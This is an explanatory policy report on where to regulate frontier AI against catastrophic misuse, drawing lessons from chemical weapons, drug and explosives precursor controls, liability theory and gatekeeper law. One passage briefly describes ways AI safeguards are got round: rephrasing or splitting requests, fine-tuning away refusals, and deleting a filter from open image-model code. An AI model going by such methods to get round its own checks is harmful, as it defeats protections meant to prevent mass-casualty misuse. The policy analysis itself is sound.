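# Where to control a general-purpose technology that can enable catastrophic misuse: lessons from chemical precursors for frontier AI

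## What are upstream and downstream control points?

Some of the chemicals in pesticides and ballpoint pen ink can also be used to make chemical weapons, as Standfield notes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2021). Almost all buyers want them for pesticide or ink, but a very few might want to kill with them, and the chemicals look the same in either case. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem. At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The same systems can supply detailed information about making biological and chemical weapons. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon.

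A **control point** is a step between raw input and harmful act at which a rule can stop, slow or reveal misuse. A government that wants to prevent rare mass killings while preserving ordinary uses can choose among several control points. It can restrict who makes the technology, who sells it, who buys it or what people do with it, or it can leave all that alone and concentrate on catching people who plan attacks. **Upstream** points are closer to the making of the technology, which in AI means chips, training and the model. **Downstream** points are closer to its use and effects. The terms are relative, so a shop that sells a chemical is downstream of the factory and upstream of the buyer.

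A **general-purpose technology** is one that most of the economy uses and whose makers cannot foresee most of its uses. Electricity is the usual example, and AI models like those behind ChatGPT also qualify. A **precursor** is a chemical that can be used to make a weapon, a drug or an explosive, and it usually has legitimate uses too. No single precursor is as versatile as an AI model, though the chemical industry as a whole comes close.

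*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. The paper concedes that "harmful" is a contested, political word. The term **catastrophic misuse** is less contested because it covers only deliberate use that causes mass casualties or comparable damage. For example, SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, would have set the threshold for "critical harms" at mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025).

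### The two chains

The steps from a bulk chemical to an attack roughly match those from an AI chip to an attack, though the middle steps match least closely.

| Chemical chain | AI chain | What a rule at this step could do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers make bulk chemicals | Firms design AI chips and fill data centres with them | Make producers report output; restrict exports |
| Plants turn some of these into precursors | Developers train a model, which exists as a file of weights | License the maker; inspect the plant or test the model; demand secure storage |
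| Distributors and shops sell the precursor | The developer gives people access to the model | Require checks on customers, records and reports of suspicious requests |
| Someone synthesises a toxic agent | Firms and individuals adapt the model and build applications on it | Forbid some activities; put duties on whoever adapts or deploys |
| The agent becomes a weapon | Someone acts on the model's output, in a laboratory or on a computer network | Detect and interrupt preparations; control the materials they need |
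| Attack | Attack | Limit the damage; find and punish the attacker |

Anderljung and Hazell divide the same process into fewer stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. An attacker acquires AI and non-AI capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm by some route, and society responds. They point out that a rule applied at an early stage can take effect at a later one. For example, if a developer keeps records that police with a warrant can use to trace an output to a user, the records don't stop that user's misuse, but they make punishment more likely and so may deter others.

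The top of the chemical supply chain consists of many companies. Britain's national authority collects legally required information on chemical activities from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Anyone in Britain who wants to produce, possess or use certain very toxic chemicals also needs a licence. The British law implements the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a treaty with 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the treaty's inspections. OPCW (2025) reported 200 inspections of industrial sites during 2024, including 137 at plants outside the treaty's schedules, which are legal lists that group chemicals into tiers with different duties.

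Distributors, shops and online sellers stand between the factory and the user, and they far outnumber the manufacturers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the duties that the European Union's rules on explosives precursors place on them: a supplier must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a licence before the sale, and report suspicious transactions or unusually large purchases. This is **customer screening**, which means checking who a buyer or user is, and whether the stated purpose is plausible, before supplying something.

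After a precursor is sold, very few people try to turn it into a toxic agent and then into a weapon, and those who do hide it. The Convention forbids these steps broadly. Under its **general purpose criterion**, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. But regulators cannot collect declarations from people they have not identified, so rules at this end of the chain depend on police, intelligence services and the threat of prison.

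### How an AI model gets made and reaches its users

The AI chain produces a model, which in its current form is a large network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between these units are numbers called **weights**. During training, the model works through examples, and a program adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The next stage, post-training, includes **fine-tuning**, which is further training on a much smaller set of data to make the model good at a particular task or to change how it behaves.

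**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which a machine doing a trillion operations a second would take about 300,000 years to perform. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that threshold and xAI's Grok-3 about 46 times the threshold. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and some statutes use training compute to identify these models.

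Few organisations can work at this scale. Epoch AI's data on chip sales cover the flagship AI chips of six companies: Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI also estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The US government took advantage of this concentration in October 2022, when it restricted exports of AI chips to China.

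The next control point is the developers who train the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier firms in the United States. Worldwide, Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP had 33 entries from a dozen developers by mid-2025. By comparison, 350 organisations report on chemicals in Britain alone. The British figure includes universities and firms that only use the chemicals, so the two counts are not fully comparable, but there are still far fewer AI developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that the number of models above the same threshold would grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

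How much a rule can achieve after training depends heavily on how the developer gives people access to the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and send out only the model's answers, either to users on a website or to other companies' software through an application programming interface (API). A developer can instead publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify this **open-weight model** themselves.

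The difference matters because a developer can apply more safeguards when it runs a model on its own servers. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who its users are, monitor accounts for misuse and close the bad ones. Even then, users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. With open weights, the developer can't monitor use or close accounts, and the other safeguards depend on the user's cooperation. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, whose safety filter a user could switch off by deleting a few lines of code. A developer also can't recall a model after publishing it.

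The chain is much wider downstream. Williams and colleagues use the term *downstream developer* for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model, such as a firm that adapts one for hospitals. They estimate that there are thousands of these developers and that the number is rising. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted over 900,000, many of them apparently variants of existing ones. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. It can also remove the refusals that the original developer trained in, so a rule that binds only the upstream developer may no longer be effective by the time the model reaches a user. After the downstream developers come hundreds of millions of users,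 a few of whom intend mass harm.

For a chemical attack, the AI chain and the chemical chain join where the attacker buys a precursor. A model can explain and troubleshoot, but it cannot supply the chemical, so every control on chemical sales still applies. Biological weapons have a similar control point, because companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers request. Existing law already relies on controlling materials. Anderljung and Hazell observe that much of the export control connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts access to the chemicals themselves, not to information about their toxicity or production. A cyberattack has no such material step, so the downstream end of the AI chain offers fewer opportunities to control it.

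How much the AI part of the chain matters depends on **uplift**, which is how much a tool adds to a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what was already available. The evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one recent study in which AI systems without safeguards gave people substantially more help than the internet alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they used few participants and weaker models. Some experts still think most novices would fail at getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out the procedures.

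### Three targets, and why chemistry

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI have three broad targets. Model-based regulation applies to models with certain features, usually defined by training compute, as SB 1047 would have done. Entity-based regulation applies to companies with certain features, such as their annual spending on AI research. Use-based regulation applies to what people do with a model, whoever made it. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based rules, with a smaller role for rules on models and uses. These targets differ from steps in the chain, because a law that applies to a company can cover its data centres, the security of its weights and its dealings with customers at once.

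Comparisons between AI and chemical regulation date back to at least 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed chemicals, along with biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology, among the fields whose regulatory successes and failures might inform AI policy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives more specific reasons for the comparison. Chemical weapons have no legitimate use, but their precursors, production equipment and factories do. Harmful production is easy to conceal and hard to distinguish from legitimate production. AI regulators face the same difficulty when a model gives the same answer to a chemistry student and a poisoner. The chemical regime also needed the support of private companies, which worried about the cost of inspections and the loss of trade secrets, as AI companies do now.

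The Convention's best-known success is the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents from eight states, which its inspectors had verified by July 2023. But those were weapons that governments had admitted to owning, so their destruction is little evidence of whether precursor controls stop a small group from making new ones. To address that problem, the OPCW monitors trade in listed chemicals, and in 2025 it was drafting guidelines to prevent sales to terrorists, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons*. Its Executive Council made emerging technologies a standing agenda item in 2024, and in March 2026 a working group of its scientific advisers published a full report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*.

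## What makes one point in a supply chain worth controlling?

A government could leave every step of the supply chain uncontrolled and rely on liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it. Liability has advantages over rules that apply beforehand, so the case for controlling any point in the chain begins with the situations in which liability fails.

### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

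In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares liability with safety regulation on four considerations: whether regulators or private parties know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Private parties often know more, which favours liability. For example, someone felling a tree in their own garden knows more than any official about the danger to the neighbour's garage. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid every year.

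The companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the other two considerations can outweigh these advantages. Suppose a firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best if the firm chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h

But a firm that has assets y, and a probability q of facing a lawsuit after an accident, has reason to minimise only

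x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If the firm is poor or hard to sue, it expects to pay for only part of the harm and spends less on care. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring a fixed amount of care before the firm may operate. However, the regulator in the model doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard asks too much of safe firms and too little of dangerous ones.

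Shavell gives an example in which the firms' potential harms range from $10,000 to $100,000. The best uniform standard makes each firm spend $86.12 on care. If each firm has $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, liability alone works better than this standard. Using both is better still, with the standard lowered to $70, because the threat of a lawsuit makes most firms spend more than that. If each firm has $60,000 and a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit, liability alone works worse than the standard, and adding liability to the standard brings no benefit.

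Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Catastrophic misuse would leave a far larger share of the harm unpaid. If the same person caused $500 million in damage, the threshold in California's SB 1047, they could pay for 0.006% of it.

These models describe carelessness, though, and someone who plans a mass poisoning wants the harm to happen, so no amount of liability will make them take more care. The models fit others in the chain better. A shop that asks its customers no questions, or an AI developer that skimps on safeguards, doesn't want an attack and could make one less likely by spending more. It may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe, or may escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the attack back to it.

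Shavell's 1986 paper considers several remedies and finds a weakness in each:

- Compulsory insurance makes people pay for the risks they create, but if the insurer can't observe how careful they are, they may take less care than before.
- A minimum level of assets keeps out people who can't pay for the worst case, including some who could easily pay for the expected harm.
- Safety rules are only as good as the regulator's ability to write them.
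- Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it is costly for society.
- Liability can extend to third parties, which helps to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

### Who should have the duty?

Several third parties usually stand between a raw input and an attack. A standard way to choose among them comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) treats the main purpose of accident law as minimising the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005) recounts how this led Calabresi to look for the **cheapest cost avoider** and put the legal responsibility on that party. The cheapest avoider needn't be the person most to blame. For example, a shop assistant might prevent a poisoning by spending two minutes checking a licence.

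It is often unclear who the cheapest avoider is. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests that the cost should then go to whoever can most easily use the market to get the cheapest avoider to act. For example, an AI developer may not know how a hospital's software uses its model, but it can demand safeguards in its contract with the software firm. This works less well for an open-weight model, because the developer may never find out who downloaded it.

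Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, objects that Calabresi condemned negligence law without studying how it worked in practice. Calabresi also asserted that workers' compensation had made an enormous difference to the rate of workplace accidents. Posner cites later research that leaves it unclear whether it made any systematic difference, and some that suggests it increased injuries by making workers less careful. A control point that looks cheap and effective on paper could likewise prove ineffective or harmful.

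*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) contains the theory closest to customer screening. It examines the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. The traditional examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman sets four conditions for making someone a **gatekeeper**. First, the misconduct must be serious, and the penalties a state can realistically impose on wrongdoers must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeepers' own incentives to prevent it must be missing or too weak. Third, gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what wrongdoers want or who else they could turn to. Fourth, the law must be able to make gatekeepers detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

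Catastrophic misuse clearly meets the condition that the misconduct be serious. AI less clearly meets the condition about incentives, because several companies added safeguards in 2025 without being legally required to. However, voluntary safeguards don't prevent misuse of systems from companies that decline to add them. Whether gatekeepers can prevent misuse reliably and at low cost depends on where they are in the supply chain.

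*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that holding gatekeepers liable is justified only if adding this liability to other deterrents reduces wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives would, which is very hard to show. The paper is about corporate wrongdoing, where the law can also punish the company and its managers. Its argument is weaker when the wrongdoers are attackers who have little money and don't expect to survive or get caught, because the threat of punishment does little to deter them.

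### Six tests for a control point

The theory suggests six practical tests, though none of these authors sets them out as a list.

1. *Few actors.* How many people or firms would the rule bind? The regulator has to find each of them, explain the rule and check compliance. Numbers also affect reliability: if 1,000 shops sell a chemical and 99% of them screen customers properly, an attacker still has ten shops to choose from.
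2. *Telling misuse from honest use.* Can anyone at this point distinguish an attacker from an ordinary customer? If not, the rule must either let both through or stop both.
3. *Lack of substitutes.* Could the attacker get the same thing from another seller or another country, or use a different chemical or model? Kraakman's condition about reliability fails if the answer is yes.
4. *Visibility to an inspector.* Safety rules beat liability in Shavell's model because firms must meet the standard before they operate. That advantage shrinks if nobody can check. A chemical plant has buildings, deliveries and accounts that an inspector can compare with one another, whereas someone can copy a file of model weights onto a drive and leave no trace at the site.
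5. *Cost to honest users.* Calabresi's total includes the cost of prevention, and at most control points almost everyone who pays it is honest. They lose time, money and privacy, and some give up on useful work.
6. *Time left to act.* How long is there between the moment when the rule reveals a problem and the harm? Compensation can come years after a car crash and still do some good, but it can't undo mass deaths. Early warning also gives the police time to investigate and lets a regulator correct its own mistakes.

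The second and sixth tests often conflict, because evidence of misuse gets clearer as the time left to act runs out. When a firm trains a model or a factory makes a bulk chemical, there may be years left to act, but there is no attacker yet, so nothing distinguishes misuse from honest use. By the time someone has bought an unusual combination of materials, lied about the reason and looked for a target, their intention is fairly clear, but there may be only days left.

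One response is to match the severity of a rule to the evidence available at that point in the chain. A duty to keep records or store weights securely can reasonably apply to every developer, because it doesn't imply suspicion of any of them. Refusing a sale or arresting someone requires evidence about that person. A government can use both kinds of rule, although dividing duties along the chain creates other difficulties.

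### Finding ten culprits among ten million users

People easily overestimate how well a check can tell misuse from honest use. Suppose an AI service has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and runs a check that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Few real checks would be this accurate. The check would flag about ten malicious users and about 100,000 honest ones, so only about 1 in 10,000 flagged users would be planning an attack.

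Now suppose all ten attackers also need a rare input that only 10,000 people buy, and the seller runs an equally accurate check on those buyers. The check still catches about ten attackers, but it wrongly flags only 1% of the other 9,990 buyers, or about 100 people.

| | All users of the service | Buyers of the rare input |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Culprits among them | 10 | 10 |
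| Culprits flagged | about 10 | about 10 |
| Honest people flagged | about 100,000 | about 100 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a culprit | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 11 |

The same check gives better results in the second case because culprits make up one in a thousand of the people it examines instead of one in a million. To do as well among all 10 million users, it would have to wrongly flag only 0.001% of honest people, a thousand times fewer than it does now. If each case took an hour, investigating the AI service's flags would take about 50 investigators a year, while one investigator could get through the seller's flags in three weeks.

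The example generously assumes that every attacker has to buy the rare input and that few honest people want it. If five of the ten attackers can manage without it, the seller's check catches only about five, and the chance that a flagged buyer is an attacker falls to about 1 in 21. If the input is a chemical used in ballpoint pen ink, it might have so many buyers that checking them would be little better than checking all users of the AI service.

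How a company applies a check also matters. If an AI service checks every conversation, wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and makes its errors independently, an honest user who has 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. False flags are tolerable if the company only asks about the user's purpose, but much less so if it closes the account or calls the police.

### Over-blocking and displacement

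Critics of gatekeeping argue that it stops too many honest people and that determined wrongdoers go elsewhere. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, makes the first point about internet companies. Its *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) warns that making these companies liable for what users post, or requiring them to filter it, burdens free expression, privacy and innovation.

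A gatekeeper's incentives explain why it might block too many customers. Suppose a shop earns $5 on a sale and would have to pay $1 million if the buyer turned out to be an attacker. It loses money on average by selling to anyone whose chance of being an attacker is above 1 in 200,000. If it refuses a group of customers whose chance is 1 in 100,000, it turns away about 100,000 honest people for each attacker. The shop loses only $5 per refusal, but the refusal may end a customer's research project. Over-blocking is worse when the attacker can buy from another shop instead, which is called **displacement**, because the refusals then hurt honest customers without preventing any harm.

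One reply is that the law can reward specific precautions instead of punishing every bad outcome. In Shavell's analysis, a party under strict liability pays for any harm it causes, so extra caution always reduces its expected bill. Under a negligence rule, a party that takes the required care owes nothing, so it has little to gain from going further. A law could therefore require the shop to check a licence, keep a record and report suspicious orders, and protect it from liability if it does. The shop would then have no reason to refuse a customer with a valid licence and a plausible order.

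An attacker displaced to another supplier loses time and may have to pay more, learn a new method or approach someone who reports the request. Some will give up, and the history of precursor controls offers some evidence of how many.

Both replies work better for chemicals than for AI models. A chemical seller can check a licence, whereas an AI developer often has only the wording of a request to go on. Laidlaw (2010) argues in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that traditional ideas of gatekeeping don't suit the internet, where gatekeepers mainly control the flow of information. An AI developer that refuses to answer a question is doing much the same. Its refusal also does little to stop an attacker who can download a comparable open-weight model.

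## How do chemical regimes decide what to list?

A seller can check a customer's licence only if the law specifies which chemicals require one. Governments usually do this with a schedule, which is a list of controlled chemicals. Schedules are easy to apply because a laboratory can tell whether a barrel contains a listed substance, but a chemist can often evade them by making a similar chemical that isn't listed. The regimes for chemical weapons, drugs and explosives have dealt with this weakness in different ways, and none has removed it.

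### Danger and commercial use

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the criteria that member states must consider when deciding which schedule a chemical belongs in.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past as a weapon | Development, production, stockpiling or use | Not a criterion | Production, stockpiling or use |
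| Toxicity and other properties | *Would* enable use as a weapon | *Could* enable use as a weapon | *Might* enable use as a weapon |
| Role as a precursor | Final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical | Final stage of making, or otherwise important for, a chemical in Schedule 1 or the toxic part of Schedule 2 | Important for making a chemical in Schedule 1 or a precursor in Schedule 2 |
| Commercial use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

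A chemical's tier therefore depends on how dangerous it is and how much industry needs it for legitimate purposes. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, yet it is in Schedule 3, below some precursors that are themselves much less toxic. Industry makes millions of tonnes of phosgene a year, mainly for plastics, and could not do so under the rules for nerve agents.

The criteria leave room for judgement. They set no minimum toxicity or tonnage, and a chemical doesn't have to meet all of them. For example, Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, but it includes a nitrogen mustard that doctors have used for decades to treat cancer.

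### Why the schedules do not define a chemical weapon

The Annex states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They determine where routine declarations and inspections apply. Article II of the Convention contains the definition, known as the general purpose criterion. Under it, whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on the holder's purpose and on whether the chemical's type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

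Sarin, a nerve agent, is easy to classify. It is in Schedule 1 because it is extremely toxic, armies have stockpiled and used it, and it has no commercial use. A laboratory may still hold a small amount to test gas masks or antidotes, and that amount isn't a chemical weapon.

Thiodiglycol, which ink makers use, is listed in Schedule 2 as a precursor. Ten tonnes of it in an ink factory's store is an industrial material, but the same ten tonnes is legally a chemical weapon if a group acquires it for an attack, even if nobody has processed it. Quantity matters too, so an ink maker with fifty times as much as its production could use would have to explain why.

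Chlorine isn't in any schedule. The German army used it at Ypres in 1915, and OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine seems to meet at least two of the criteria for Schedule 3, because it has been used as a weapon and industry makes it in large quantities. But waterworks and plastics factories worldwide depend on it, so listing it would bring a very large number of legitimate sites into the inspection system. The general purpose criterion still makes chlorine illegal as a weapon, but the Convention has no routine check that might reveal someone diverting it.

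The criterion and the schedules compensate for each other's weaknesses. The criterion covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet invented, but it depends on the holder's intention, which an inspector can't measure. A schedule doesn't depend on intention, so an inspector or customs officer can apply it without knowing anything about the holder, but it covers only the chemicals its drafters thought of.

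A definition based on purpose can also cover too much. American prosecutors charged a woman under the law that implements the Convention after she spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox, causing a minor burn to the rival's thumb. The law applied if read literally, since the chemicals were toxic and the purpose wasn't peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it doubted Congress had meant an anti-weapons law to cover an ordinary local assault.

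The Convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, by their effects, as unscheduled chemicals that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure. States must declare the ones they hold for this purpose, but officials still wanted to know which chemicals the definition covered. According to *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition for non-chemists, the OPCW's scientific advisers considered 60 candidates and advised that 17 fitted. The broad definition therefore led to a list, but this list can grow without a change to the treaty.

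### Listing families of chemicals

In that edition the three schedules had 43 numbered entries: 12 in Schedule 1, 14 in Schedule 2 and 17 in Schedule 3. They cover far more than 43 chemicals because many entries describe a family, defined by a fixed core and the groups of atoms that may be attached to it. One entry in Schedule 2, for example, has two positions that can each hold any of four small groups, which makes ten different combinations. The entry exempts two of these by name, so it covers the other eight and their salts.

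Other families have no fixed size. Another entry in Schedule 2 covers every chemical with a certain structural feature, whatever else is in the molecule, except for chemicals already in Schedule 1 and one insecticide. An entry like this removes the easiest way to evade a list, which is to change a part of the molecule that doesn't matter. The exemptions reduce the burden on honest users, but drafters can only exempt legitimate uses they know about.

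Even when a treaty lists a whole family of chemicals, there can be disputes over whether a particular chemical is covered. Most known substances have a registry number, and a customs office might check only whether a shipment's number is on the list. The OPCW's scientific advisers warned against this. A version of a listed chemical that contains a different isotope of one of its elements can have another number, or none, although it is the same chemical for the purposes of the treaty. They recommended that all such variants count as listed.

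### Amending the schedules after the Novichok poisonings

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. A local woman died that summer after handling a discarded bottle of it. Novichoks weren't in the schedules, but under the general purpose criterion this one was a chemical weapon as soon as someone held it to poison people. The omission affected verification because states didn't routinely have to declare Novichoks, as they did other nerve agents.

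The Convention has a shortened procedure for changing the schedules. A member state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who evaluates it, and the 41-member Executive Council recommends whether to adopt it. If the Council recommends adoption and no member state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any member state objects, the conference of all member states decides. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

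The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks in October 2018, and Russia later made its own proposal. In November 2019, the conference adopted the joint proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus, adding four entries to Schedule 1, including a group of nerve agents chemically unrelated to Novichoks. These were the first changes to the schedules since the Convention came into force in 1997. They took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

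That is slow, but the delay did limited damage because the ban already covered unlisted chemicals. Speed matters more in a regime that prohibits only listed chemicals. Listing also publicly reveals which structures governments consider dangerous. This was a reason for discretion about Novichoks, but it became much weaker once newspapers around the world were discussing them.

### Drugs and explosives

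The 1988 United Nations drug convention lists precursors in two tables. Table I consists mostly of chemicals that become part of the drug molecule, and Table II mostly of solvents, acids and other chemicals used in production. Exporters face stricter notification rules for Table I.

A government or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties, can start the process of listing a chemical. The INCB assesses whether traffickers frequently use the chemical to make drugs, and whether the resulting harm justifies international action. It must also consider how important and varied the lawful uses are, and how easily lawful users and traffickers could each switch to another chemical. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then decides by a two-thirds majority whether to list it. It makes sense to consider substitutes,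 because if traffickers can easily switch and lawful users can't, listing the chemical mainly hurts the lawful users.

The INCB also keeps a surveillance list of unlisted chemicals that traffickers might turn to. Governments ask companies to watch for suspicious orders of these chemicals, but no treaty requires them to. The EU has a similar voluntary monitoring list. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) on its drug precursor rules, national authorities give that list only to companies they trust, presumably so that traffickers don't learn what officials are watching. As a result, some firms that deal in the unlisted chemicals never see it.

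The EU's drug precursor rules sort chemicals into four categories, also based on both danger and commercial use. Category 1 contains the chemicals that form the core of a drug molecule, Category 2 contains less sensitive ones, and Category 3 contains bulk chemicals with widespread lawful uses. Category 4 covers certain medicines, and only in trade with countries outside the EU. Lawful use of listed precursors in the EU totals 10.6 million tonnes a year, so putting a bulk chemical in too strict a category could be expensive.

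Explosives precursors pose another problem, because many are household products that are harmless when weak. EU Regulation 2019/1148 therefore regulates some of them by concentration. Members of the public can buy hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant, without a licence in solutions of up to 12%. Member states may license people to buy solutions of up to 35%, but no member of the public can have anything stronger. Businesses that need stronger solutions for their work can still buy them. A concentration limit separates most household uses from most dangerous ones without anyone having to judge the buyer, but it only helps with chemicals whose danger depends on concentration.

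The regulation calls these substances *restricted*. It also covers *reportable* substances, such as acetone, the solvent in many nail polish removers. Anyone can buy acetone at any strength, but sellers must report suspicious transactions, large losses and thefts. The Commission can add a substance to the reportable group, or change a concentration limit, through a quick procedure in which the European Parliament and national governments can object. Restricting a new substance requires ordinary legislation. This division is reasonable because a duty to report barely burdens honest buyers, so a mistake does less damage and the decision can be faster.

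### Designer precursors

Traffickers have adapted to these lists by making **designer precursors**, unlisted chemicals that are closely related to a listed precursor and easy to convert into it. These chemicals have no known lawful use outside research. The Commission dates their appearance to around 2010 and attributes it to controls on traditional precursors.

Its figures cover seizures of key precursors, which contain the core of the drug molecule:

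| Year | Designer precursors (tonnes) | Traditional precursors (tonnes) | Designer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 80% |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 45% |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | 87% |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | 90% |

The totals vary too much to establish a precise trend, and a few large seizures or a change in police priorities could shift them substantially. But designer precursors made up most of the tonnage seized in every year from 2012 to 2023 except 2015, so traffickers can clearly use unlisted chemicals on a large scale.

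The history of one amphetamine precursor shows how chemical regimes decide what to list. The EU had controlled the precursor since the 1990s, and traffickers replaced it with a designer version. The EU listed that version at the end of 2013, and seizures of it then fell sharply. A new version appeared in 2018, but traffickers expected the EU to list it too and quickly moved on to another. The EU listed both in 2020 and seizures of both fell, but it had to list further replacements in 2022 and 2023. Each listing seems to have worked against the chemical it covered, but traffickers kept finding replacements.

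Adding a chemical to the EU list can easily take a year. The Commission has to consult the public and notify trading partners, and the Parliament and national governments then have two months to object. Traffickers can design a replacement in less time. They can also prepare one cheaply in advance, whereas the ordinary procedure starts only after there is evidence that someone has used a chemical to make drugs.

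EU law has a catch-all clause for unlisted chemicals, which is a little like the general purpose criterion but much weaker. Member states can choose to give their authorities powers over suspicious transactions, but only a few have done so. Officials also struggle to find enough evidence to justify intervening when a chemical is unlisted. For trade with countries outside the EU, the clause lets officials stop a shipment but not seize it, so a trafficker may get the goods back and try again.

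Designer precursors are hard to recognise even after the EU has listed them. Many have no registry number, standard name or customs code. Police and customs officers use handheld scanners that compare a sample with a library of known substances, and the library may not include a chemical new to the market. In the Commission's public consultation, 38 of 53 respondents called identification a major or moderate problem.

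Traffickers can hide a traditional precursor among millions of tonnes of lawful trade. They lose that cover when they switch to an unlisted designer precursor, because almost nobody has an honest reason to order one. Misuse is then unusually easy to tell from honest use, provided that someone recognises the chemical. For the same reason, a broad ban would inconvenience few people apart from researchers.

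### Listing chemicals before traffickers use them

The obvious remedy is to list a controlled chemical's relatives along with it. An annex to the European Commission's assessment compares three ways to do this, using a list of about 110 actual and potential designer precursors for amphetamine-type drugs. The first names each chemical. The second names a base molecule and the families of chemicals that derive from it, often with a limit on their size. The third gives a general chemical formula with specified variations and covers any substance that fits.

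| Method | Chemicals on the list that it misses | Chemicals it adds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name each chemical | 0 | 0 | Traffickers can move to any relative not on the list |
| Name families | 18 | 56 | Some families include chemicals with lawful uses |
| Give a formula | 6 | 73 | Complex to write and to check |

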